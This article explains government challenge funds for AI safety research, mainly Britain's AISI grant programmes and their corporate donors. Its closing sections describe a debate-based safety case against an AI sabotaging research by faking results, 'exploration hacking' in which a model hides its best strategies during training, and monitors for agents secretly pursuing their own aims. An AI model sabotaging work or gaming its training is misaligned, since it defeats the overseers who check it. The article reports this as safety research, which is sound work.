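# Government challenge funds for AI safety research and the outside researchers they pay

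## What a public challenge fund for AI safety is

A public challenge fund for AI safety is a pot of government money that outside applicants compete for to pay for research on a stated problem. The applicants are mainly universities, companies and non-profit groups. AI safety here means the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through a fault in the system or through misuse by a person. Governments have run such funds since 2023, often while employing their own scientists on the same questions.

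Britain has published the most complete rules for these funds. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, opened three grant programmes between May 2024 and July 2025. The second, called the Challenge Fund, is a good example. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced £5 million for it in March 2025, in grants of up to £200,000, and AISI's *Grants* page lists a minimum grant of £50,000. If AISI spends the whole sum within those limits, it will fund between 25 and 100 projects. The fund covers four problem areas, which include failures of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids; attempts to bypass a model's safeguards; and human oversight of systems that act on their own.

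### Grants, contracts, prizes and staff

A government can pay for research in several ways, which differ mostly in who picks the question and who bears the loss if the work fails.

In a challenge fund, the state names a problem and researchers propose ways of attacking it. With responsive grants, the funder keeps a standing budget, scientists propose whatever research they think worth doing, and other scientists rank the proposals. In Britain, most responsive grant money passes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a budget paper from what was then the science department, lists £38.6 billion for UKRI over four years, including £14 billion for curiosity-driven research and £8 billion for work on the priorities of government and society. A challenge fund is closer to the second of these categories.

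A procurement contract leaves the researcher less room than a grant. The government specifies a product or service, and a supplier who fails to deliver it has not earned the money. For example, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, lists £80 million in the October 2026 Budget for "R&D procurement" from British companies that develop solutions to government problems. Under a grant, the funder pays for a competent attempt, and a finding that the method does not work is a legitimate result. The difference matters in AI safety because often nobody can yet write the specification. A department can order a thousand hours of model testing, but not, sensibly, a proof that a model is trustworthy.

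A challenge fund pays people to look for a solution, whereas a challenge prize, despite the similar name, rewards a solution already found. Prize contestants pay for their own work and the government pays the winner afterwards, so the contestants bear the risk and a small university group with no reserves may never enter. The same Budget also includes a £15 million AI Challenge Prize, which starts with healthcare.

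The remaining option is in-house research, done by a government body's own staff. Managers choose the questions and can change them within a week, which grant agreements don't allow.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Challenge Fund combines features of several kinds of funding. It also welcomes proposals outside its priority areas, much as a responsive funder would. It pays only after the grantee has incurred the costs and reported on agreed milestones, which is more like a contract. Each shortlisted applicant also gets a Research Sponsor, an AISI expert who helps improve the proposal before the final decision.

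### The bodies involved

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better fitted a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's purpose is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the ministerial answer *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025). It also develops ways to reduce those risks.

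For most of its life, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which made it part of the ministry rather than an arm's-length agency. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that research funding moved to an enlarged business and science ministry. Another joint programme between AISI and UKRI would therefore probably involve two departments, whereas both bodies were under the same one when the first programme opened. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

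UKRI is much larger than AISI and has a much wider remit. Its capital budget, where British accounts record research spending, was £9.2 billion in 2025-26. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, for purposes ranging from healthcare to energy-efficient computing. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a smaller British agency that funds long-term, high-risk projects. Its capital budget was about £184 million in 2025-26, and the UK government plans to raise its overall budget from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029-30.

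In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly in universities, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research of interest to the military. The nearest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian CAISI) is an unrelated body with the same initials. AISI announced a partnership with the Canadian body in May 2024.

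### The main programmes

AISI opened its first grant scheme at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* describes the scheme's subject as systemic AI safety, which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI, rather than changing the model itself. UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, helped deliver the scheme. The Alignment Project, the largest of the three schemes, deals with the model itself and covers alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Greenberg, in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*, names Canadian CAISI, Amazon and Anthropic among its partners.

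| AISI programme | Launched | Subject | Money announced at launch | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 22 May 2024 | Institutions and infrastructure that rely on AI | Up to £8.5 million | Closed to applications, 20 projects under way |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | Four AI security and safety problems | £5 million, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | Taking applications in June |
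| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Making AI systems do what people intend | £15 million | Newly launched |

Two related programmes fall outside this group. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems dates from 2023, before any of AISI's grants, and AI Forge, the newest, dates from June 2026.

### Why pay outsiders

The plainest reason for paying outside researchers is that a government laboratory does not employ the right people for every question, and for some questions it has no reason to. AISI built its reputation on testing models, but the Systemic AI Safety Grants were for other kinds of research. One example in the launch announcement was how to curb fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them, which calls for people who understand social media companies and their users. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary who announced the grants,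 said that the task required "a broad and diverse pool of talent and disciplines". One of the programme's two leaders, Shahar Avin, was himself on secondment to AISI and had been a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

It is debatable how far the state is unable to hire technical staff, since AISI shows that a government can recruit them when it tries. The government's newest research body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, is meant to do the same. The announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints, says that the lab will draw talent from industry and universities, as AISI does, and have enough autonomy to move fast. Yet the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation rather than part of a ministry, which suggests that somebody in government doubts that the ordinary civil service suits such people. The case for using grants to obtain skills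 seems strongest where AISI needs an expert for a year rather than long term.

A second argument is that a fund can start many lines of safety research at once and drop most of them, which is useful because nobody knows which will work. Christopher Summerfield, an AISI research director who led the systemic programme with Avin, said that it should produce "a huge body of ideas". The plan was to develop the most promising proposals into longer projects that might receive more money. Funding twenty small projects is a cheap way to find out where a large one might be worthwhile. An in-house team of the same cost would have to choose its two or three directions at the start, and its staff would then have built their careers on them.

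AISI's programmes give little support to another argument for outside funding, that it checks the government's own science. The argument is sound in principle, because a laboratory that designs a test, runs it and reports the result to ministers can miss its own mistakes, and an academic with no stake in the test is well placed to point them out. But the Challenge Fund's published aims are research in line with AISI's strategic focus, novel projects, and closer ties between AISI and academia, and they don't include checking AISI's work. A grantee who has shaped the proposal with an AISI expert and meets AISI regularly to report progress may be poorly placed to audit its work, even if the research is excellent.

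All three arguments also depend on the research not happening without the grant, a condition funders call additionality. If a university would have done the work anyway, the state has paid for nothing new. AISI asks applicants to show that their proposals meet this condition and says it gives priority to those that do, but applicants have a strong incentive to claim that theirs qualify.

### Why keep the work inside

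Access to models is the most practical obstacle to contracting everything out. Companies let very few people examine an advanced model before its release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings on 16 June, reports a minister telling peers that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. A company that lends an unreleased model to one government laboratory has one set of staff and one building to worry about, and it would need a strong reason to extend the same trust to twenty university departments.

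The need for secrecy supports the same conclusion. Research on whether a model helps someone to make a biological weapon can produce results that nobody should publish, and academics' careers depend on publishing. Government also holds information that it cannot share with a grantee. In a speech at the CYBERUK conference, the Security Minister named classified intelligence as the thing that industry could not replicate (UK government, 2026).

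The third common argument is about speed, and the same speech complicates it by crediting industry, not government, with speed and agility. That is probably right about building products, but an in-house team can answer an urgent question about a particular model sooner because it can start the same day. Successful Challenge Fund projects were to be announced within 12 weeks, which is quick for a research grant but too slow for a model that a company plans to release next month. So AISI's own staff will tend to run the tests that ministers need before a release, while grants suit questions that will still be worth answering in a year.

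### The grants beside AISI's own budget

The 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million. The government's list of research allocations includes the figure, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* says it is part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. Neither source gives a yearly amount. WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) dates the £2 billion from 2026-27 to 2029-30, which would give AISI an average of £60 million a year. That period fits the accounting rules, because research counts as capital spending and HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets capital budgets to 2029-30, but day-to-day budgets only to 2028-29. Over three years, the same money would average £80 million a year.

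A column in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of the equivalent US agency at $10 million. The British figure is believable because it is close to the four-year average, but it comes from an opinion piece and is hard to check against the departmental accounts. DSIT's estimate for 2025-26 shows UKRI and ARIA separately in its chart of capital spending but omits AISI, and the budget heading that covers AI also covers broadband and the communications regulator.

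The grant programmes are small by comparison. The sums announced at launch for AISI's three schemes add up to £28.5 million, which is about 12% of the £240 million and less than half of one year's budget at the four-year average. The government's share is smaller still, because partners provide part of the Alignment Project's money. The comparison is rough because the systemic grants predate the settlement and the projects run over different years, but no plausible correction would make outside research the larger part of what AISI does.

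In October 2026 the budget grew by half. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, for testing, research and developing technical standards. The announcement gives no period for the funding, so the annual amount is uncertain.

The Budget announcement also reserves none of the £120 million for outside grants, and techUK's breakdown of the package likewise gives AISI's increase as a single line. The omission is more telling because the Treasury did name a challenge fund elsewhere in the same list. That fund gets £25 million of the £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, a programme to defend the country's computer systems with AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) calls it the AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund. It is five times the size of AISI's own Challenge Fund, but it supports British firms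 that build cyber defences, and research into whether AI models are safe is at most a small part of that. AISI remains free to spend some of its new money on grants, and its record since 2024 suggests that it will want to.

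## Where the money comes from and what its donors can influence

A government can share the cost of a challenge fund with other donors. In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money or services and one body runs the competition for all of them. Pooling makes the fund larger, but AI safety research may then depend on money from companies that sell AI. How much this matters depends on whether the rules let donors read the applications, score them, choose the research questions or see the results early.

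### NSF and Open Philanthropy

NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 with two private partners, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to award $20 million over two yearly rounds, with about nine awards in each and up to $1.5 million per project. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, which would pass the money on to the researchers it selected. If the $20 million includes that grant, Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme.

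Under the call, NSF ran the peer review and made the awards. The donors could observe the review and see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviewers' comments with the names removed. NSF also promised to share the grantees' annual and final reports with the donors. No employee of either donor could take part in a proposal, even as an unpaid collaborator.

The donors' main influence probably came before the competition began, when these limits did not yet apply. A donor that helps to create a programme on its preferred subject has more influence than most reviewers. According to the call, the programme builds on goals that NSF shared with its partners, and it excludes work that improves safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy.

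The awards suggest that Open Philanthropy had little control after that. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, most of them about robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems. A University of Virginia team, for example, set out to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic road situations. Only two of the projects plainly concern generative AI. Open Philanthropy made its gift under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and it might well have chosen different projects itself.

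The 11 projects are probably only the first round. Their total is close to one year's planned budget, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Faculty from ASSET and GRASP awarded inaugural grants* dates the university's two projects on the list to the programme's first year. The list also doesn't cover the whole programme, because Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes another award of $400,000.

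The programme then ended. Its grantees met other researchers in the field in Philadelphia in February 2025, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) mentions only the 2023 and 2024 calls. NSF has since archived the programme's page. The original call covered only those two years, so the programme seems to have finished on schedule rather than been cut short. Its longest projects could run into 2028.

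### The Alignment Project's coalition

AISI's Alignment Project has many more donors than the NSF programme and looser rules about what they may do. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, six new members and a new total of £27 million.

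| Type of member | Joined in July 2025 | Joined in February 2026 | Amounts published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA | None | None |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian CAISI, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australian AI Safety Institute | C$1 million from CIFAR |
| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS |
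| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

OpenAI's grant is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. Neither AISI nor the government has broken down the other £6.4 million of that increase or said how much AISI itself contributed, so their announcements don't show whether most of the fund is public or private money.

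How OpenAI's money reaches researchers is also somewhat unclear. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, which Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer. Renaissance may hold the money and pay the researchers, or it may only handle the paperwork. An intermediary can protect grantees from a donor if it controls the money, but probably not if it only processes payments on the donor's instructions.

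CIFAR, a Canadian research charity with government backing, has named the four projects it supports, all led by researchers in Canada (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One, at the University of Alberta, will develop statistical methods for estimating failures so rare that ordinary testing would never catch them. Each project gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, so the C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of the four, and fewer if it also has to pay for computing.

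CIFAR makes these grants through the research programme of Canadian CAISI, so in this case Canada's contribution has gone to researchers in Canada. If other members do the same, the £27 million is more like a set of separate budgets with a shared application form than a single fund. A good applicant could then be rejected because no member had money for that country or subject.

A coalition's money can also run out. In February 2026 the government expected a second round that summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's website, described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to run other academic grants. AISI gives no reason, but it reports that the first round awarded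 over £27 million. That was all the money the coalition had announced, so another round would presumably have needed new contributions.

### Cash, credits and venture capital

The £27 million total may combine kinds of support that differ quite a lot in value to a researcher. Cash is the most flexible, since researchers can spend it on salaries and on equipment from any supplier.

At the launch, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in compute credits, which are prepaid use of cloud computers or AI models. It is unclear from the government's announcement whether the credits were part of the £15 million or an addition to it. If they were part of it, up to a third of the launch money could be spent only on Amazon's cloud services. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also supplies computing resources. Their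 value has not been published.

A million pounds of computing credits is worth a million pounds to a team that would otherwise have bought that much computing from the same company at the same price. The credits are worth less to a team that would have bought elsewhere, and almost nothing to a mathematician who works on paper. They normally cost the donor less than their face value, because the price includes a profit margin. The donor may also gain a future customer, since a research group that has built its experiments on one company's platform will have trouble switching.

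Venture capitalists, unlike donors, buy part of a company and hope to sell it later for more. The Alignment Project offers to introduce these investors to researchers who want to turn a safety method into a product. Companies that apply must accept extra terms from the coalition. Neither AISI nor the government has published how much venture capital is available or said whether the £27 million includes it.

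### Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government has accepted a much larger contribution in kind for its AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect disease outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will do its own research and is not a challenge fund, but it will receive more in credits from AI companies than in cash from the government. The government is putting in £100 million. According to the announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI has promised £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits. Both will also give the lab access to models they don't offer to everyone, and Anthropic will provide technical support.

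The companies are nominally contributing twice as much as the state, but the lab can't use credits to pay a biologist or run a laboratory, and it would have to use AI models on a huge scale to spend £200 million on them. Anthropic's pledge is also for "up to" a set amount, so credits that the lab never uses cost the company nothing. Even at face value, Anthropic's share is worth about $134 million, roughly 1% of its operating expenses last year, which CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts at more than $12 billion.

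The access may be worth more than the credits. If a company restricts its most capable biology models, a government can't get them by paying the list price, so a promise of access is valuable even if the £200 million figure is generous. Access also makes the lab dependent on its suppliers. If a company withdraws its model, the lab may lose what its tools are built on, which is harder to replace than a cash donation. Having two main suppliers reduces this risk somewhat, as do research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British biology company.

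The conflict of interest seems milder than it would be at AISI, because the lab's first tasks concern outbreaks and treatments rather than the safety of its donors' products. It could become more serious later, because the lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, and the lab might have to report that a donor's model has made such a risk worse.

People also move between governments and donors. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and previously advised the Prime Minister on AI. The article doesn't suggest anything improper, but such moves are a reason to make the terms of donors' gifts public.

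### Who may influence the selection

Companies that help fund the Alignment Project have a more direct interest in the research, and two documents are relevant to how much they can influence it.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out how applications were to be judged in the 2025 round. A panel assesses the full applications, and each member of the funding coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funding decisions follow from these reviews. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight a funder's score carries or whether a funder has a veto. AISI and its partners may also remove an applicant whose organisation fails their background checks.

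When OpenAI joined seven months later, it said its funding does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. It said the money only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund can support.

These texts are compatible, because the guidance gives funders a permission that OpenAI may not have used. The dates support OpenAI's account. Applications closed in September 2025, AISI planned to decide in November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. A donor arriving that late probably couldn't have shaped the questions or the shortlist.

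OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out that its staff scored applications. The existing process allows funders to score, so a funder could do so and still truthfully say it had left the process alone. I doubt OpenAI meant this, but it would have been clearer to say that no OpenAI employee read or scored an application. The statement also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS were in the coalition from the start, before reviewers had read anything, and the guidance gave them the same right to score.

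A donor can also influence which projects get funded without scoring any proposals. Suppose a panel approves 80 projects but has money for only 50. If a new donor pays for the next ten in order of rank, it has no say in the choice. If it instead picks its ten favorites from the remaining 30, it shapes the portfolio, even though all ten passed review. OpenAI's statement fits the first arrangement more naturally but doesn't exclude the second.

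AISI could settle most of these questions by publishing a table of the 101 proposals it shortlisted for full applications. The table would list each proposal's panel score, any funder's score, the decision and the source of the money, with the names of unsuccessful applicants removed. It would show whether a funder's score had ever moved a project above or below the funding cutoff. Publishing the agreement between OpenAI, Renaissance Philanthropy and AISI would show whether OpenAI could reserve its money for particular projects. NSF needed to disclose less afterwards because it had ruled out scoring by donors before anyone applied.

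Funders may benefit just from reading the applications. A proposal might describe a new way around the safeguards on a company's model months before the researchers publish it. Applicants who expect that company to read their plans may choose a more cautious project. NSF's two donors could also read proposals, but neither sold AI models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus. They include Zico Kolter, whom Transformer identifies as an OpenAI board member, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, one of the first 60 grantees. Kolter was appointed months before OpenAI contributed. Alignment is a small field, and an advisory board with no such ties would probably know much less about it. But the guidance contains no conflict-of-interest rule for advisers or funders. AISI may well have an internal rule, which would be easy to publish.

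### What sponsorship does to findings

Researchers have measured the effect of company money most thoroughly in medicine, where manufacturers pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. It covered 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

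Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

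Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so the difference did not come from obviously careless methods. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) from six papers. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which the usual quality checks do not detect. The comparisons are observational, so part of the gap could have another cause, such as companies funding trials of products that already look promising.

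This evidence applies only partly to AI research. A drug company often designs and runs the trial of its own drug, but OpenAI doesn't design or run the research of the Alignment Project's grantees. Many of the projects also have no result that a donor would obviously prefer. Economists from Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and it is hard to say which findings would favour OpenAI. The medical evidence is much more relevant when a grantee tests a donor's own model or safeguard. In those cases, readers would need to know who paid for the work even if its methods had been carefully reviewed, because the sponsored medical studies passed most such checks.

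The Cochrane figures don't measure bias in the choice of questions, which may matter more for a fund like this one. The Alignment Project's two priority questions are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. An AI company has good reason to welcome answers to both. It might be less keen to pay for research on whether it should delay a model, or on how regulators could force it to. AISI set the questions before OpenAI joined, and the technical focus may reflect what its scientists know best, so the choice of questions isn't evidence of interference. But a fund that relies on companies has some incentive to avoid questions that would drive them away.

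### The case for taking company money

The main argument for accepting the money is that it pays for more research. OpenAI's £5.6 million is more than the £5 million AISI announced for its entire Challenge Fund. The average project receives £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects), so OpenAI's grant would pay for about a dozen. If AISI had refused it, those projects would have gone unfunded unless AISI found the same sum elsewhere. I find this argument fairly strong, given how little of AISI's own budget goes to outside researchers.

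One reply is that companies should pay through a tax instead of donations. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* argues that AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that governments should therefore fund academic work on it. Most of the workshop's participants were academics who would benefit from such funding, but the economic reasoning is sound enough. If companies underinvest in safety, a government could tax them and spend the proceeds without giving them a role in the fund. However, a tax needs legislation and the finance ministry's support, while OpenAI's grant was available at once.

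Companies can also provide access to models and computing that universities lack. OpenAI says its own staff concentrate on research that needs advanced models and a great deal of computing, while outsiders are better placed to do exploratory and conceptual work. It considers that outside work especially valuable if today's methods stop working on future systems and the field needs ideas that the big laboratories have not pursued.

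That is a good reason to fund outsiders, but it weakens the argument based on access. Conceptual research mostly needs salaries and time, which a government can provide. Experiments on advanced models do need the companies' help, and credits and access are worth accepting for them even when cash from the same company would be harder to justify. These experiments are also the most likely to embarrass the donor, so grantees who depend on a company for access are most exposed to pressure from it when their independence matters most. A contract could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for the whole project, whatever the researchers find.

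### A fund that no government runs

The AI Safety Fund is an industry-backed fund with no public body in charge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners and over $10 million. These four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The philanthropic money came from Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

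The fund supports the same sort of people as the government programmes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. Some of this work could well produce findings that the donors dislike, so it would be unfair to assume that companies fund only research that suits them.

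The fund's weakness is that the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, now runs it. At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund and stood between the companies and the researchers. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. That may be a sensible use of a small balance, but the companies now have more say over the research questions than they did under Meridian.

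Because a government runs the Alignment Project, Parliament can question ministers about its grants and auditors can examine them. This is an advantage over the AI Safety Fund, even though some of the project's terms remain unpublished. But Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both, so a researcher who wants to avoid depending on them can't do so just by applying to AISI instead.

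## How government research teams share the work with outsiders

AISI's scientists write the questions that the Alignment Project invites outsiders to answer, whoever supplies the money. They also do alignment research, so they have to decide which problems to keep, which to offer to others, and how to use the answers.

### Why the team publishes an agenda

AISI's alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025, about twelve weeks before the Alignment Project opened. The team aimed to break proposals for aligning AI into smaller problems and to get other researchers to help solve them. It particularly wanted specialists who had never worked on alignment, and it planned to pay them.

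The team's main reason was coordination. A training method is of little use unless people can afford to run it and have reason to trust it, so research on proving that methods work and research on making them cheaper depend on each other. Researchers who choose their problems alone can't easily see connections like this. The team thinks they drift towards problems that are attractive in theory or easy to test, and neglect others that matter as much.

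The team thinks most of the problems on its list are also separable, so a mathematician could solve one without understanding the whole plan. It estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems. Pfau (2025), a member of the team, had described the funding side of the plan about two weeks earlier in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. The team would find the problems that a safety argument depends on and pay for as many attempts at each as it could.

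### A safety case built on debate

The team finds these problems by writing safety cases. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The developer breaks one broad claim into narrower claims until each has evidence behind it. A safety case *sketch* has the same structure, but some of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and these gaps become research problems.

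In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. The company sends a question to a copy of the system in a data centre with no outside connection. The system works for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the system might sabotage the research by faking its results, and the company's staff might not be able to tell.

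The proposed safeguard is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a human judges, and the winner gets a reward. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent, so training favours honest answers. In the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, a "prover" splits its argument into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true. The debate follows one branch of the argument until it reaches a question small enough for a person to judge.

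The company would then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, once the system is in use, because the company keeps checking its work by debate and retraining it.
4. Errors at that rate are too few to cause serious harm.

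The fourth claim depends on a calculation. Suppose that successful sabotage needs at least 100 bad actions and the system takes 2,000 actions before each reset. An error rate of 1% would mean about 20 bad actions, too few for sabotage even if all of them were deliberate. An error rate of 10% would mean about 200, and the safety case would fail. These numbers are illustrative, and a real company would have to estimate its own.

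Buhl and colleagues also give an upper limit on the damage over a longer period. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between retrainings, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, grows no faster than a constant times ρk√T + ρε′T. Per decision, the first term shrinks as the system keeps running, but the second stays at ρε′. Retraining can therefore correct drift in the system's behaviour, but not a debate game that rewards wrong answers.

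The argument applies only where a few errors are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably excludes the most dangerous systems, and they don't think today's techniques could support a strong case even in this limited setting.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a system they have already built. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, because the sketch is largely about how to train the system. But the sketch works through only one threat, research sabotage, and leaves malicious code and the system's escape from the data centre for later. This matters to a funder because any hazard missing from the safety case will also be missing from the questions for outsiders.

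### Which problems staff keep

The sketch has several gaps, and AISI's alignment team offered outsiders at least one task on each of the main ones.

| Gap in the argument | What could go wrong | Example of a task for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration hacking | A model avoids its best strategies in training, so training never reinforces them | Train models to do this on purpose and test ways of preventing it |
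| Obfuscated arguments | A false argument survives because neither debater can find the flaw | Build a dataset to see whether such arguments arise in practice |
| Stability | Small errors in the estimator's probabilities change the verdict | Prove theorems that turn unstable arguments into stable ones |
| Systematic human error | A debater wins by exploiting biases that judges share | Design a debate that stops the prover from sending such questions to a judge |

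AISI staff kept part of the work on obfuscated arguments for themselves. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could quickly produce a long argument, while its honest opponent might need an impossible amount of computing to find the mistake. A paper listed on AISI's research pages presents a new protocol that lets the honest debater win with about as much computing as its opponent. Pfau names Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind as the leader of this work, so even the part that stayed close to AISI involved a company researcher.

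The new protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities don't change the outcome. If an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful. AISI then asked outsiders to work on much of this remaining problem. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, one of the Alignment Project's lists of questions, AISI asks whether theorists can adapt results from error correction, which makes unreliable calculations reliable, to arguments in ordinary language. It also asks them to prove that the estimator needs an exponential-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time can increase extremely fast as the problem grows, or to find a counterexample.

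These questions suit outside researchers because a complexity theorist can work on them with pencil and paper, and other theorists can expose a wrong proof fairly easily. AISI also works on this subject itself. Simon Marshall, a research scientist on its alignment team, works mainly on complexity theory and debate. Some overlap seems necessary, because a team with no theorists of its own would struggle to choose between theoretical proposals or notice when one had succeeded.

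The published questions also help with recruitment. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an online forum for users of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, to find people to attend an event. When Srinivas asked there why AISI wanted complexity theory, Geoffrey Irving, one of AISI's senior scientists, pointed him to the list of questions (Srinivas and Irving, 2025). AISI's call notice welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment, but the institute was less open to people new to research. It warned in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that applicants without evidence of having delivered relevant work were less likely to succeed.

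### From one gap to a grant

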